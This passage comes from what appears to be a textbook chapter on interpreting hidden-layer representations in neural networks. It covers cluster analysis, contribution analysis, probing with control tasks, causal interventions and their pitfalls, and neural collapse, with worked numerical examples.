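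Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether the prediction targets alone could produce word groups like Elman's. They trained a similar network, which predicted less accurately than his. When they averaged its hidden activations by current word, nouns and verbs separated poorly. The groups were much clearer when they averaged by the next word. They then clustered the words without a network, using only the probabilities of the words that followed each one. The resulting tree was very similar to the one from their network's averages by current word.

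This is expected, since the network's task was to learn those probabilities. "Man" and "woman" have different input codes, but the same kinds of words follow them, so their average targets are nearly the same. The targets contained word categories implicitly, not as outputs, but the network still had to learn them from one example at a time.

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, has a result that is harder to explain in this way. The new network had 70 hidden units and learned longer sentences, including these two:

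- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

In both sentences, the main verb must agree with the first word, and the same three words come between them. Elman applied PCA and followed the second component from word to word. Its values differed between the two sentences from the first word until the main verb, then converged. During "who boys", the current word and the next word are the same in both sentences, so neither can explain the difference. An untrained network might also keep some trace of the first word, but nothing would make that trace disappear just when agreement no longer depends on it.

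The fourth component separated nouns from verbs, and the eleventh helped to show how clauses nested inside one another. A plot of only the first two components would have missed both. This is one way that features with high variance can hide others.

Researchers still use such methods to look for categories that are not among the outputs. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained networks to distinguish new objects in the sky, such as supernovae, from false detections. They used only two labels, but plots of a hidden layer showed subclasses among the false detections. False detections have various causes, including cosmic rays and badly aligned images, and those with different causes can look different in the raw images. To tell how much of the grouping comes from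 training, one would have to compare it with a grouping of the raw images.

### Contribution analysis

Cluster trees and PCA treat all hidden units alike, whatever their outgoing weights, so the patterns they show can look very different from what the output layer responds to.

Bullinaria's pronunciation network pronounced every training word correctly, including exceptions. But in a cluster tree of words containing "i", "give" was in the long-vowel branch with "gibe", and "pint" was in the short-vowel branch with "tint". The distances between words reflected similarities in spelling more than in pronunciation.

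Contribution analysis, which D. Sanger introduced in 1989, takes the outgoing weights into account by replacing each activation with the unit's contribution to an output (activation times outgoing weight). Suppose that the "indoors" output in the first household network has weights of 2, 1 and −2 from the three hidden units, and comes on if the total is above 7:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
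|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 26 | 14 | −24 | 16 |
| Dog | 18 | 12 | −32 | −2 |
| Fork | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Spoon | 16 | 4 | −4 | 16 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

Cat and spoon are 15 units apart in the hidden layer, but their totals are the same. The difference between animals and tools, which dominated the cluster tree, cancels out in the totals.

The differences between cat and spoon cancel only when the contributions are summed. The separate contributions differ by 10, 10 and −20, so a cluster tree built from them could also place the two far apart. Using separate contributions still removes the influence of units whose outgoing weights are zero and reduces the influence of units with small weights.

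Bullinaria plotted words by their totals for the long and short vowels. "Give" and "pint" fell on the correct sides of the boundary, as they had to, because the totals determine the network's answers and those answers were right. The plot is more useful for showing how close each word was to the boundary. Exceptions such as "pint" were among the closest.

Contributions also help when some connections bypass the hidden layer, as in the exclusive-or network with one hidden unit. The hidden activations then show only part of the solution, but one can calculate contributions for input units in the same way as for hidden units. Shultz and Elman did this in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* for networks that add hidden units during training. In one task, each input was a point in a square, and the correct answer was the same for diagonally opposite quarters, as in exclusive-or. Three networks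 reached different solutions, some with more hidden units than others, but PCA of the contributions grouped the 100 points by quarter in all three.

Sanger's original definition also multiplies each contribution by the sign of the target, so a positive number always means a push towards the correct answer. This can make different contributions look alike. Shultz and Elman trained networks to tell apart two interlocking spirals, in which each point has a counterpart on the other spiral, directly opposite across the centre. PCA of the contributions grouped each point with its counterpart, although the networks had learned to give them different answers. If a unit contributes +3 for one point and −3 for the other, multiplying by the targets' opposite signs makes both +3.

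Shultz and Elman saw some value in leaving out the target's sign, since a network doesn't have access to the target when it processes an input. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994) adopted this simpler version in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*. Its drawback is that a contribution's sign no longer shows whether the contribution helped the network reach the correct answer.

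## Whether information found in a hidden layer is used

Cluster trees and principal components show whichever features vary most in a hidden layer. Researchers can look for a particular feature directly with a probe, but the network may not use a feature that the probe finds. To check whether it does, researchers have to change the activation patterns and see what happens to the output.

### Linear probes

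To probe a hidden layer, researchers run many inputs through a trained network while keeping its weights fixed. They record the layer's activation pattern for each input and label it with the value of the feature being tested for. A linear probe for a yes-or-no feature has one weight per hidden unit and a bias, and it outputs "yes" when the weighted sum of the activations plus the bias is above zero. The researchers train the probe on some of the patterns and test it on the rest.

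A probe's accuracy means little on its own. If 90% of the inputs have the feature, a probe that always predicts "yes" is 90% accurate. With only a few inputs, such as the canary, salmon, oak and rose, a linear probe can fit any labels.

A linear probe does the same calculation as an output unit, so if the probe can predict a feature, the next layer could compute that feature with a single weighted sum. Baker and colleagues point out that this test may be too strict for a brain, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. It may also be too loose, because connections in the brain are sparse, and a neuron may not receive all the signals that the probe combines.

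A probe with its own hidden layer can find features that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute features that the network has not. For example, it can learn exclusive-or from the two raw inputs, even though no earlier layer has computed the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activation patterns preserve all the information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Baker and colleagues remark that if everything a probe can learn counted as represented, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects.

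### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the same probe a second, control task that the network cannot have learned. They probed ELMo, a language network far larger than the ones in earlier sections, for each word's part of speech, using 45 possible tags. In the control task, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe has to memorize the tags word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

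| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only slightly better than the linear probe at predicting parts of speech, but it is much better at memorizing. Its high score on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about what the network encodes.

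*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe just memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. This accuracy dropped substantially when the probe received activation patterns from an untrained network, so it depends on the patterns as well. Selectivity is thus safer for comparing two probes on one layer than for comparing two layers, since random tags would also be hard to learn from a layer that no longer distinguishes individual words.

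### An easy feature and a hard one

Even a selective probe doesn't show how prominent a feature is or whether the network uses it. Lampinen and colleagues separated these questions in the four-layer network that learned to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether an odd number of four other inputs were on). The remaining 27 of its 32 inputs were irrelevant. Both features played the same role, since each determined one output.

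The share of the hidden layer's variance that a feature explains is

R² = 1 − Σ‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² / Σ‖h(x) − h̄‖²

Here h(x) is the activation pattern for input x, ĥ(x) is the best linear prediction of that pattern from the feature, and h̄ is the average pattern. In the invented fruit network, brightness predicts the first unit exactly and leaves a variance of 0.25 unexplained in each of the other two units. The total variance is 25.5, so R² is 1 − 0.5/25.5, or about 98%.

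Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the trained network's last hidden layer, and the hard feature for around 5%. This is why only the easy feature showed in the plot of the two main directions.

The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard feature.

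Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the easy feature dominates only because the network learns it first. They trained networks on one feature until the networks had learned it, then added the other. The easy feature still dominated when the hard one came first, although the gap narrowed. Training on the easy feature first changed little.

Another reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. A network can compute exclusive-or as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The hidden units differ between these solutions, and much of their activity represents intermediate steps that don't match the final answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also predicted the activation patterns from all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs, which captures any such step. A large gap remained when the network had learned both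 features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard one first. So the order of learning and the variety of solutions together seem to explain the bias.

Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, though the networks output both perfectly. The bias towards easy features is not universal. In networks fully trained with moderate dropout and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

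### What the easy feature hides

This bias affects most methods for reading whole activation patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components of the hidden layer, the network's output for the easy feature was still perfectly accurate. Its output for the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four components. Training on additional easy features moved the hard feature into even later components.

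Representational similarity analysis can mislead in the same way. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another.

Researchers also use regression to predict the activity of one system, such as a brain, from that of another. A good prediction may mostly reflect easy features that both systems share. Conversely, two systems may compute the same hard feature so differently that no linear regression can predict one system's activity from the other's.

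In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues say the bias that concerns them is in the conclusions researchers draw. One might still object to the word "bias", because the network really does compute the features differently, and the difference has consequences. When the researchers trained a new classifier on the hidden layer, using a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifier relied more on the easy feature if the predictions were reliable. Ignoring variance would not prevent biased conclusions, because a layer also contains a lot of noise. In a network with two outputs, only two directions in the last hidden layer can affect the answers.

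Variance also depends on a unit's scale, which can change without affecting the network's output. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bare multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, the network gives the same answers, but the unit's variance becomes 100 times as large. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, argues on such grounds that hidden activations belong to a particular set of weights, not to the function the network computes. They can still be useful, since the last hidden layer mostly beat Armenta's proposed alternative in his own tests for detecting manipulated images.

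The 2025 paper's most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way to compute with encrypted data. A toy version can add digits. To encrypt 3, we add a secret key, 9, and keep the last digit, 2. To encrypt 4, we add the key 5, which gives 9. Someone without the keys can add 2 and 9 and keep the last digit, 1. To decrypt that result, we subtract both keys, which gives −13, and add 10 twice to get 7, the correct sum. If the keys are random, the encrypted digits look like noise, but the addition still works. Full schemes can carry out any series of additions and multiplications on encrypted data, and every intermediate result stays encrypted.

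A system can compute with features that no simple probe would find, as homomorphic encryption does, but that does not make it likely in an ordinary small network. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical limits like speed push networks towards simpler codes. In a classifier, the last hidden layer must hold the information for the answer in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, because the output layer computes only weighted sums.

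### Changing an activation and predicting the output

A causal test changes how a hidden layer represents a feature and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Lampinen and colleagues ran this test on a network that reports an easy feature and a hard one. For each feature, they took the activation pattern predicted when it is present, subtracted the pattern predicted when it is absent, and added multiples of this difference to the layer's activations or subtracted them. Shifting the activations this way for the easy feature reversed the network's answer about it for every test input and changed none of the answers about the hard feature. The same was true in reverse for the hard feature, except that extremely large shifts also affected answers about the easy one. Smaller shifts were enough to reverse the answers about the hard feature, because it accounts for less of the variance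 in the activations. The network therefore uses both features, even though the hard one is barely visible in a plot.

Causal tests can also check a hypothesis about the steps a network goes through. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, copy part of the activation pattern from one input, A, into the network's run on another, B. For a direction v of length 1, the new pattern is

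h_new = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

where v·h is the weighted sum of the activations in h with the weights in v. The pattern for B keeps everything except its position along v, which now comes from A.

One example is a network whose output should be on only when both inputs are on. Its hidden units have no activation function and compute h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. The output is on if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0. If a researcher is right that h₁ carries the first input, then copying h₁ from the run on 11 (both inputs on) into the run on 01 (only the second on) should turn the output on.

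| Copied from 11 into 01 | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | off |
| The first hidden unit | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | off |
| The direction (0.94, 0.34) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | on |

The hypothesis about the single unit fails, but the direction passes. The network does carry the first input separately, in a distributed code.

Nobody knows the right direction in a trained network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues search for it by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. They tried this on a network with 16 units in each hidden layer. The network received four objects and had to answer "true" if the left pair and the right pair both matched, or if neither did. A natural solution is to check each pair and then compare the results. The score is the share of copying experiments in which the network gives the answer the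 hypothesis predicts, and guessing scores about 50%.

| Hypothesis about the first hidden layer | Best score |
|---|---|
| It encodes whether each pair matches | 100% |
| It encodes whether the left pair matches | 90% |
| It encodes which object comes first | 52% |

The best method that used whole units instead of directions reached only 73% for the first hypothesis. The network seems to have encoded the match itself, because the directions for "the left pair matches" did not break down into separate codes for the objects. These scores are the best of three searches and were measured on the same data that guided the search, so they are somewhat inflated.

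If changing part of a hidden layer's activation pattern changes the output as predicted, that is much stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a probe's accuracy is. The test shows this effect only for the inputs tested, and it does not establish that the network normally works this way or that no other direction would do as well.

### When causal tests mislead

A search for directions in a hidden layer can find some that work only by coincidence. Geiger and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks, which performed at chance on the matching task. The search could not raise the score in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 inputs, because there was far more random structure to choose from.

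In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the search to use flexible nonlinear transformations instead of directions. They proved that this can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, under assumptions that include each layer preserving all the information about the input. In practice, their search scored over 80% on the matching task even with an untrained network. As with a strong probe, the problem is that the transformation does the computation itself. Searching only for directions avoids this problem but assumes that the network encodes features linearly.

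Even a single direction can give a false result. Consider an invented network in which an input x connects directly to the output. The hidden unit h₁ copies x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ is always 0. The output is on if x + 2h₂ is above 0.5. The hidden layer plays no part in the answer. Now copy from the run with x = 1 into the run with x = 0, along the diagonal between the two units, (0.71, 0.71):

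| Copied into the run with x = 0 | h₁ | h₂ | x + 2h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| The whole hidden pattern | 1 | 0 | 0 | off |
| The diagonal direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | on |

The output changes just as if the hidden layer carried x to the output. The diagonal combines h₁, which varies with x but doesn't affect the output, with h₂, which affects the output but never varies in normal use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this a dormant pathway in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) and found examples in a language model.

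Copying the whole pattern shows the problem in the invented network. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same comparison for one of Makelov and colleagues' directions. Copying along that direction reduced the gap between the model's scores for two candidate answers by 46.7%, while copying the whole layer increased it by 8%. The check is not conclusive, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated by other means also had a larger effect than the whole layer. Limiting the size of the change does not help, because a change along one direction is never larger than the difference between the two natural patterns.

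Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The invented network shows that such illusions are possible in principle, but how often they arise in practice remains in dispute.

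Removing the direction that a probe finds can also fail to remove the feature. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer networks on sequence tasks, such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Jiang then removed the direction that a probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left. In one network, the new probe scored 98.8%, compared with 98.7% for the original.

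Removing the direction that a probe relies on does not always remove the feature from the layer. Suppose two units carry the same feature, y, so the pattern is (y, y), and the probe relies on the first unit. Removing that unit's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second unit. The network fails if its output depends on the first unit, but its output stays the same if it depends on the second. The feature is still in the layer in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

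Jiang therefore removed one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. In two larger pretrained networks, accuracy fell by 71% and 89% of its original level, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 3%. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), earlier work with a similar method, amnesic probing, had already shown that a probe's accuracy need not match a feature's importance for the task. But even repeated removal only deals with information that a linear probe can find. A linear probe can't read the answer to exclusive-or from the raw inputs, so this test would treat them as containing no information about the answer before anything was removed, even though they determine it.

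Other parts of a network may also make up for what researchers remove, so the effect of a removal depends on how the rest of the network responds. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe such compensation in language models and compare it with a finding in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

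Causal tests also cover only the features researchers choose to test. Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that researchers usually choose these features with PCA, regression or clustering, so features with little variance may never be tested. A strong change along one direction can also hide other ways the network reaches the same answer, making it seem to use only that direction.

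### How much evidence a claim needs

Several papers in 2026 tried to settle which claims each kind of evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use three levels from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Association:** activations and a feature go together, as a probe can show.
- **Intervention:** changing the activations changes the output, on average, over the inputs tested.
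- **Counterfactual:** for one particular input, the output would have been different if the activations had been.

Evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher one. In particular, showing that changing some units is enough to change the output does not show that those units are necessary, or that they are the only mechanism involved.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That share may reflect wording as much as mistakes, because they inferred a claim's strength from its verbs. They treat "encodes" as a word that can suggest a counterfactual claim, so a researcher who used it to mean only "is decodable" could appear to overstate the evidence. They acknowledge that such verbs may just be convention, and they attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings.

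Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, think the field should worry less about such matters and judge methods by how well they work on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in the cases that matter. For example, probes can work well on one set of inputs and fail when the inputs change.

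*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) proposes a test for this worry. If removing a component damages a network's performance and restoring its original activation repairs the damage, this shows only that the repair works for that input. To show that the activation carries a particular piece of information, researchers should move it into a run on a different input and check whether the answer changes accordingly, more than it does in matched controls. Geiger and colleagues' copying experiments have this form.

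Showing that a component matters also doesn't establish what it does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. Lampinen and colleagues' test did part of this, since each direction had to change one answer without changing the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reserves the highest of its six levels of evidence for explanations that correctly predict the results of changes they were not fitted to, so a score on the data that guided the search is not enough to reach that level.

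Small networks make these demands easier to meet. The network that recognizes symmetrical rows has only 64 possible inputs, so researchers can intervene on the network for each one and check every prediction. In larger networks, a failed test is harder to interpret. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) ran three kinds of causal test on language models and found no sign of use that survived the controls, although the information could be recovered from the models' activations. The paper concludes only that its use is "not established", because three tests cannot cover every route through a network.

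## How hidden representations relate to the output categories

A classifier's last hidden layer has to make the categories separable by weighted sums, but it doesn't have to give every member of a category the same pattern. Jurafsky and Martin's exclusive-or network gives the inputs 01 and 10 the same pattern, (1, 0), but it gives 00 and 11 different patterns, (0, 0) and (2, 1), although they also share an answer. Those two patterns are further from each other than either is from (1, 0), and the network still classifies all four inputs correctly.

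Training usually continues after the network classifies all its training examples correctly, because the error is still above zero. A common error measure for classifiers is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct category. Cross-entropy is 0.105 for p = 0.9 and 0.010 for p = 0.99. Further training raises the correct output relative to the others, which tends to push the categories apart in the last hidden layer.

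### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described a pattern in large image classifiers that they called neural collapse. Late in training, the activation patterns of each category draw closer to a single point, and the points for different categories become evenly spaced.

Let h be the last hidden layer's activation pattern for a training example, and μₖ the average pattern of category k. Subtracting the average over all K categories from μₖ gives mₖ. The output unit for category k has weights wₖ and bias bₖ. Neural collapse has four properties:

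| Property | What happens as training continues |
|---|---|
| Members of a category merge | h − μₖ → 0 for every example of category k, relative to the distances between categories |
| The categories are evenly spaced | All mₖ approach the same length, and cos(mⱼ, mₖ) → −1/(K − 1) for every pair |
| The output weights line up with the averages | wₖ → αmₖ, with the same α for every category |
| The nearest average gives the answer | The category with the largest wₖ·h + bₖ becomes the one with the smallest ‖h − μₖ‖ |

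The value −1/(K − 1) follows from the mₖ adding up to zero. If each has length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This must be zero, so c = −1/(K − 1). For three categories the cosine is −0.5, an angle of 120°, and for ten it is about −0.11, an angle of about 96°. No wider angle is possible for all pairs at once.

The four properties are not independent. Papyan and colleagues proved that the last two follow from the first two if the output layer is the best one for the given patterns. The nearest-average rule, for instance, comes from expanding a squared distance. If h′ is h minus the overall average, then

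‖h′ − mₖ‖² = ‖h′‖² − 2mₖ·h′ + ‖mₖ‖²

The first term is the same for every category, and so is the last if the averages have equal lengths. The nearest average is therefore the one with the largest mₖ·h′, the quantity the output layer computes when its weights are aligned with the averages.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image data sets. All four properties became more pronounced as training went on. After training accuracy reached about 100%, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points. It rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of design and data set and fell in three, once from 65.0% to 62.4%. The researchers present the overall gain as a benefit of collapse, but they also cut the learning rate twice during training, which often raises accuracy by itself.

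These measurements mostly concern training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the finding for training images but reported that, in a network that classifies small photographs, collapse did not occur on test images.

### Why members of a category merge

In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) give a short argument for why the activation patterns of examples in the same category merge. They assume that training can set each pattern directly, and they add a penalty on the sum of the squared activations. Suppose two examples of a category have the patterns (3, 1) and (1, 1), and an output unit with a target of 1 gives 1.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. Replacing both patterns with their average, (2, 1), lowers the sum of the squared activations from 12 to 10. It also makes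 both outputs 1, so the error falls too. In general, averaging never raises the total squared error, and it lowers the penalty unless the patterns are already equal.

This argument leaves out the earlier layers, which have to produce these patterns from real inputs. A small network may be unable to do so.

### Collapse with one hidden layer

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that a form of collapse occurs in networks with a single hidden ReLU layer. They assume small starting weights and very small training steps, but no weight decay. They also make the strong assumption that the dot product of two inputs (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) is positive if the inputs belong to the same category and negative if they don't.

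Exclusive-or breaks this rule. If −1 stands for "off", the inputs 00 and 11 become (−1, −1) and (1, 1). They belong to the same category, but their dot product is −2.

When the data meet the assumption, training has two stages. In the first, the incoming weights of each hidden unit turn towards the average input of one category, or the unit switches off permanently for all training inputs. Each remaining unit is then active only for inputs from one category. In the second stage, the incoming weights of all units active for the same category line up along a single direction, so their activations stay in fixed proportion to one another.

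Take an invented example with two categories and one hidden unit for each. After training, the first unit has the weights (1, 1) and the second has (−1, −1):

| Input | Category | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | A | (4, 0) |
| (1, 3) | A | (4, 0) |
| (1, 1) | A | (2, 0) |
| (−3, −1) | B | (0, 4) |
| (−1, −3) | B | (0, 4) |
| (−1, −1) | B | (0, 2) |

The hidden layer no longer distinguishes (3, 1) from (1, 3), but its pattern for (1, 1) is half as long as its pattern for either of them. In general, each category collapses onto a line rather than a point, and the layer keeps one number per example, which measures how far the input extends along the category's direction.

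The angles differ from those Papyan and colleagues describe because ReLU activations are never negative, so patterns for different categories end up at right angles. Subtracting the overall average recovers the angles they describe. For example, if three categories have the average patterns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the subtraction turns the first two into (⅔, −⅓, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓), and the cosine between these is −0.5.

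Min and colleagues checked the theorem by training a network on handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s, which roughly meet the assumption once the average image is subtracted. Describing the images by their first three principal components left an error of about 61%. Doing the same for the hidden activation patterns left an error of about 0.2%, so nearly all their variation lay in three directions.

The theorem describes the limit of infinite training. For more than two categories, it also requires each hidden unit's starting weights to favour one category, which random weights don't guarantee. It assigns each active unit to one category, whereas Gale and colleagues found that one-hot outputs suppressed such local codes. Their data don't meet the theorem's assumption about inputs, because the dot product of two strings of 0s and 1s is never negative.

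### How the label code shapes the geometry

Papyan and colleagues used one-hot labels, which are all equally different. Massion and colleagues asked how far the even spacing depends on that choice. They used their simplified model, in which training sets the activation patterns directly, and assumed squared error and categories of equal size.

For one-hot labels, the cosine between two categories' average patterns, without subtracting the overall average, is

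−β / (K − β)

Here β is 1 if the output biases are unrestricted, and it falls towards 0 as the penalty on large biases grows. With three categories, the cosine therefore rises from −0.5 to 0. Each output's target is 1 for one category and 0 for the other two, so it averages ⅓. Unrestricted biases can supply this average, so the hidden layer only has to supply the differences from it. Without biases, the hidden layer has to supply the average too. Subtracting the overall average hidden representation gives a cosine of −0.5 in both cases.

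In this model, members of a category merge under any label code, but the other properties can fail. Rotating all the label codes together leaves the hidden averages unchanged but rotates the output weights, so the two no longer line up. Massion and colleagues conjecture that the categories are evenly spaced only if the label codes are evenly spaced.

NETtalk partly fits this. It grouped consonants by sound when its target codes were similar for similar sounds. With one-hot targets, complete collapse would leave no groups, but Rosenberg's network still grouped consonants by letter, so it had presumably not collapsed completely.

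Results from networks that predict numbers instead of categories also suggest that the even spacing comes from the labels. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained networks with eight layers of 256 or 512 units to copy the control of simulated robots. Each network had two or three target numbers, and the activation patterns in the layers near the output varied in about as many directions. The distances between these patterns followed the distances between their targets. This happened only with weight decay.

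### Signs reveal the category before collapse

Categories can be easy to read from a hidden layer well before the examples in each category merge. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced each activation in the last hidden layer to its sign, which for a ReLU unit means on or off. They then classified each test example by a vote among the training examples whose signs matched its own in the most units.

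In wide and deep networks, this method's accuracy was within three percentage points of the network's own. Those networks were far from collapse. In one set, trained to read house numbers, variation within categories still mostly exceeded variation between them. Choosing the category with the nearest average was at best 60 to 70% accurate, while the networks were about 80% accurate.

The result is much weaker for networks small enough to inspect by hand. Göring and colleagues found a substantial gap between the two accuracies in narrow or shallow networks. The first household network shows why. All three of its hidden units are on for the cat, the dog and the spoon, so their signs don't distinguish the dog, the only one of the three that belongs outdoors. In a network with many units, the signs of the other units can provide the information that one unit's sign leaves out.

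They also tested whether the networks use the signs. Flipping a random 20% of the signs in every hidden layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing. Replacing the size of every activation with a random number, while keeping the signs, cost about 2 percentage points in ordinary feedforward networks with tanh units and about 36 in those with ReLU units. (Tanh is an S-shaped function like the sigmoid, but it ranges from −1 to 1.)

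This comparison is uneven because the flipped signs could disturb all later layers, whereas in the other test the researchers restored the original signs at every layer. The second test therefore shows how much the sizes add once the signs are known, but not whether a network would withstand random sizes without restoring the signs.

In another experiment, a penalty during training made the signs differ between members of the same category. The networks still learned their training examples, but in one case, test accuracy fell to about 40% despite 97% training accuracy. Shared signs therefore seem to help networks generalize, though the penalty may have harmed the networks in other ways too.

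### What survives within a category

Under neural collapse, the output category accounts for most of the variation in the hidden representations, but other information can still be decodable. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 9.99 for cats, 10.01 for dogs and 0 for vehicles, and the output categories are "pet" and "vehicle". The outputs for cats and dogs are almost the same, but a probe with a threshold of 10 separates them perfectly.

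Such differences can survive simply because training has no reason to remove them. Take the linear network with 16 hidden units from the theory of modes, but train it only to label the canary and salmon "animal" and the oak and rose "plant". With one-hot inputs, an item's activation pattern is just its list of incoming weights. Let δ be the canary's pattern minus the salmon's, and let V be the table of output weights. The two items have the same target, so subtracting their gradient equations gives

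τ dδ/dt = −VᵀVδ

Training shrinks δ only along the directions that the output weights respond to. Two output units respond to at most two of the 16 directions, so with small starting weights roughly seven eighths of δ's squared length remains on average. After the network is trained on the coarse labels alone, a probe could therefore still tell the canary from the salmon, but it would be using a difference left over from the random starting weights rather than one the network had learned. Weight decay removes such leftover differences.

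Other differences remain because the network's solution depends on them. In Rumelhart and colleagues' symmetry network, the two hidden units divide the asymmetrical rows into two subclasses that the labels do not distinguish. A single hidden unit could not replace the two, because it would have to turn on for both large positive and large negative input sums.

Networks can also learn categories that help with the task but aren't among the outputs, as Elman's network did with nouns and verbs. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues came closer to testing what a network learns from coarse labels when they found subclasses of false detections in their astronomy network. But they didn't compare these results with the raw images or with untrained networks, so they don't show that training made the subclasses easier to find.

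For larger networks, *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* concludes that evidence from the hidden layers researchers have inspected does not support complete collapse. The disagreement with Papyan and colleagues may be partly due to differences in training time, since collapse continues long after a network stops making errors on its training data.

Even long training leaves some variation within categories. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units for 300 passes through the data. By a standard measure, variation within categories relative to variation between them fell from 1.25 to 0.004 for handwritten digits, and from 21.3 to 0.034 for small colour photographs.

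They then examined how the units' activations correlated across the examples of each category, and how much these correlations differed between random halves of the category. By the end of training, this difference was 14 to 242 times as large as at the start, depending on the data set. The increase more likely means that the remaining correlations depend on which few examples land in each half than that a rich structure survives within each category, because stable subclasses would appear in both halves.

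By the end of training, 24% to 56% of the units in the same networks' last hidden layer were inactive for every example of a typical category, but many of those units were active for other categories. Min and colleagues' theorem describes an extreme form of this pattern, though it does not cover networks this deep.

### Do hidden layers discard everything but the label?

Another line of research measures what a hidden layer keeps in bits. The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits that one provides about the other. For a layer with a finite number of possible patterns and no randomness, the information about the input is

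I(X; T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where X is the input, T is the activation pattern, and p(t) is the share of inputs that produce the pattern t. In Jurafsky and Martin's exclusive-or network, a quarter of the inputs give (0, 0), half give (1, 0) and a quarter give (2, 1). The layer therefore keeps ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The input has 2 bits and the label has 1, so this hidden layer discards half a bit that the task doesn't need and keeps another half.

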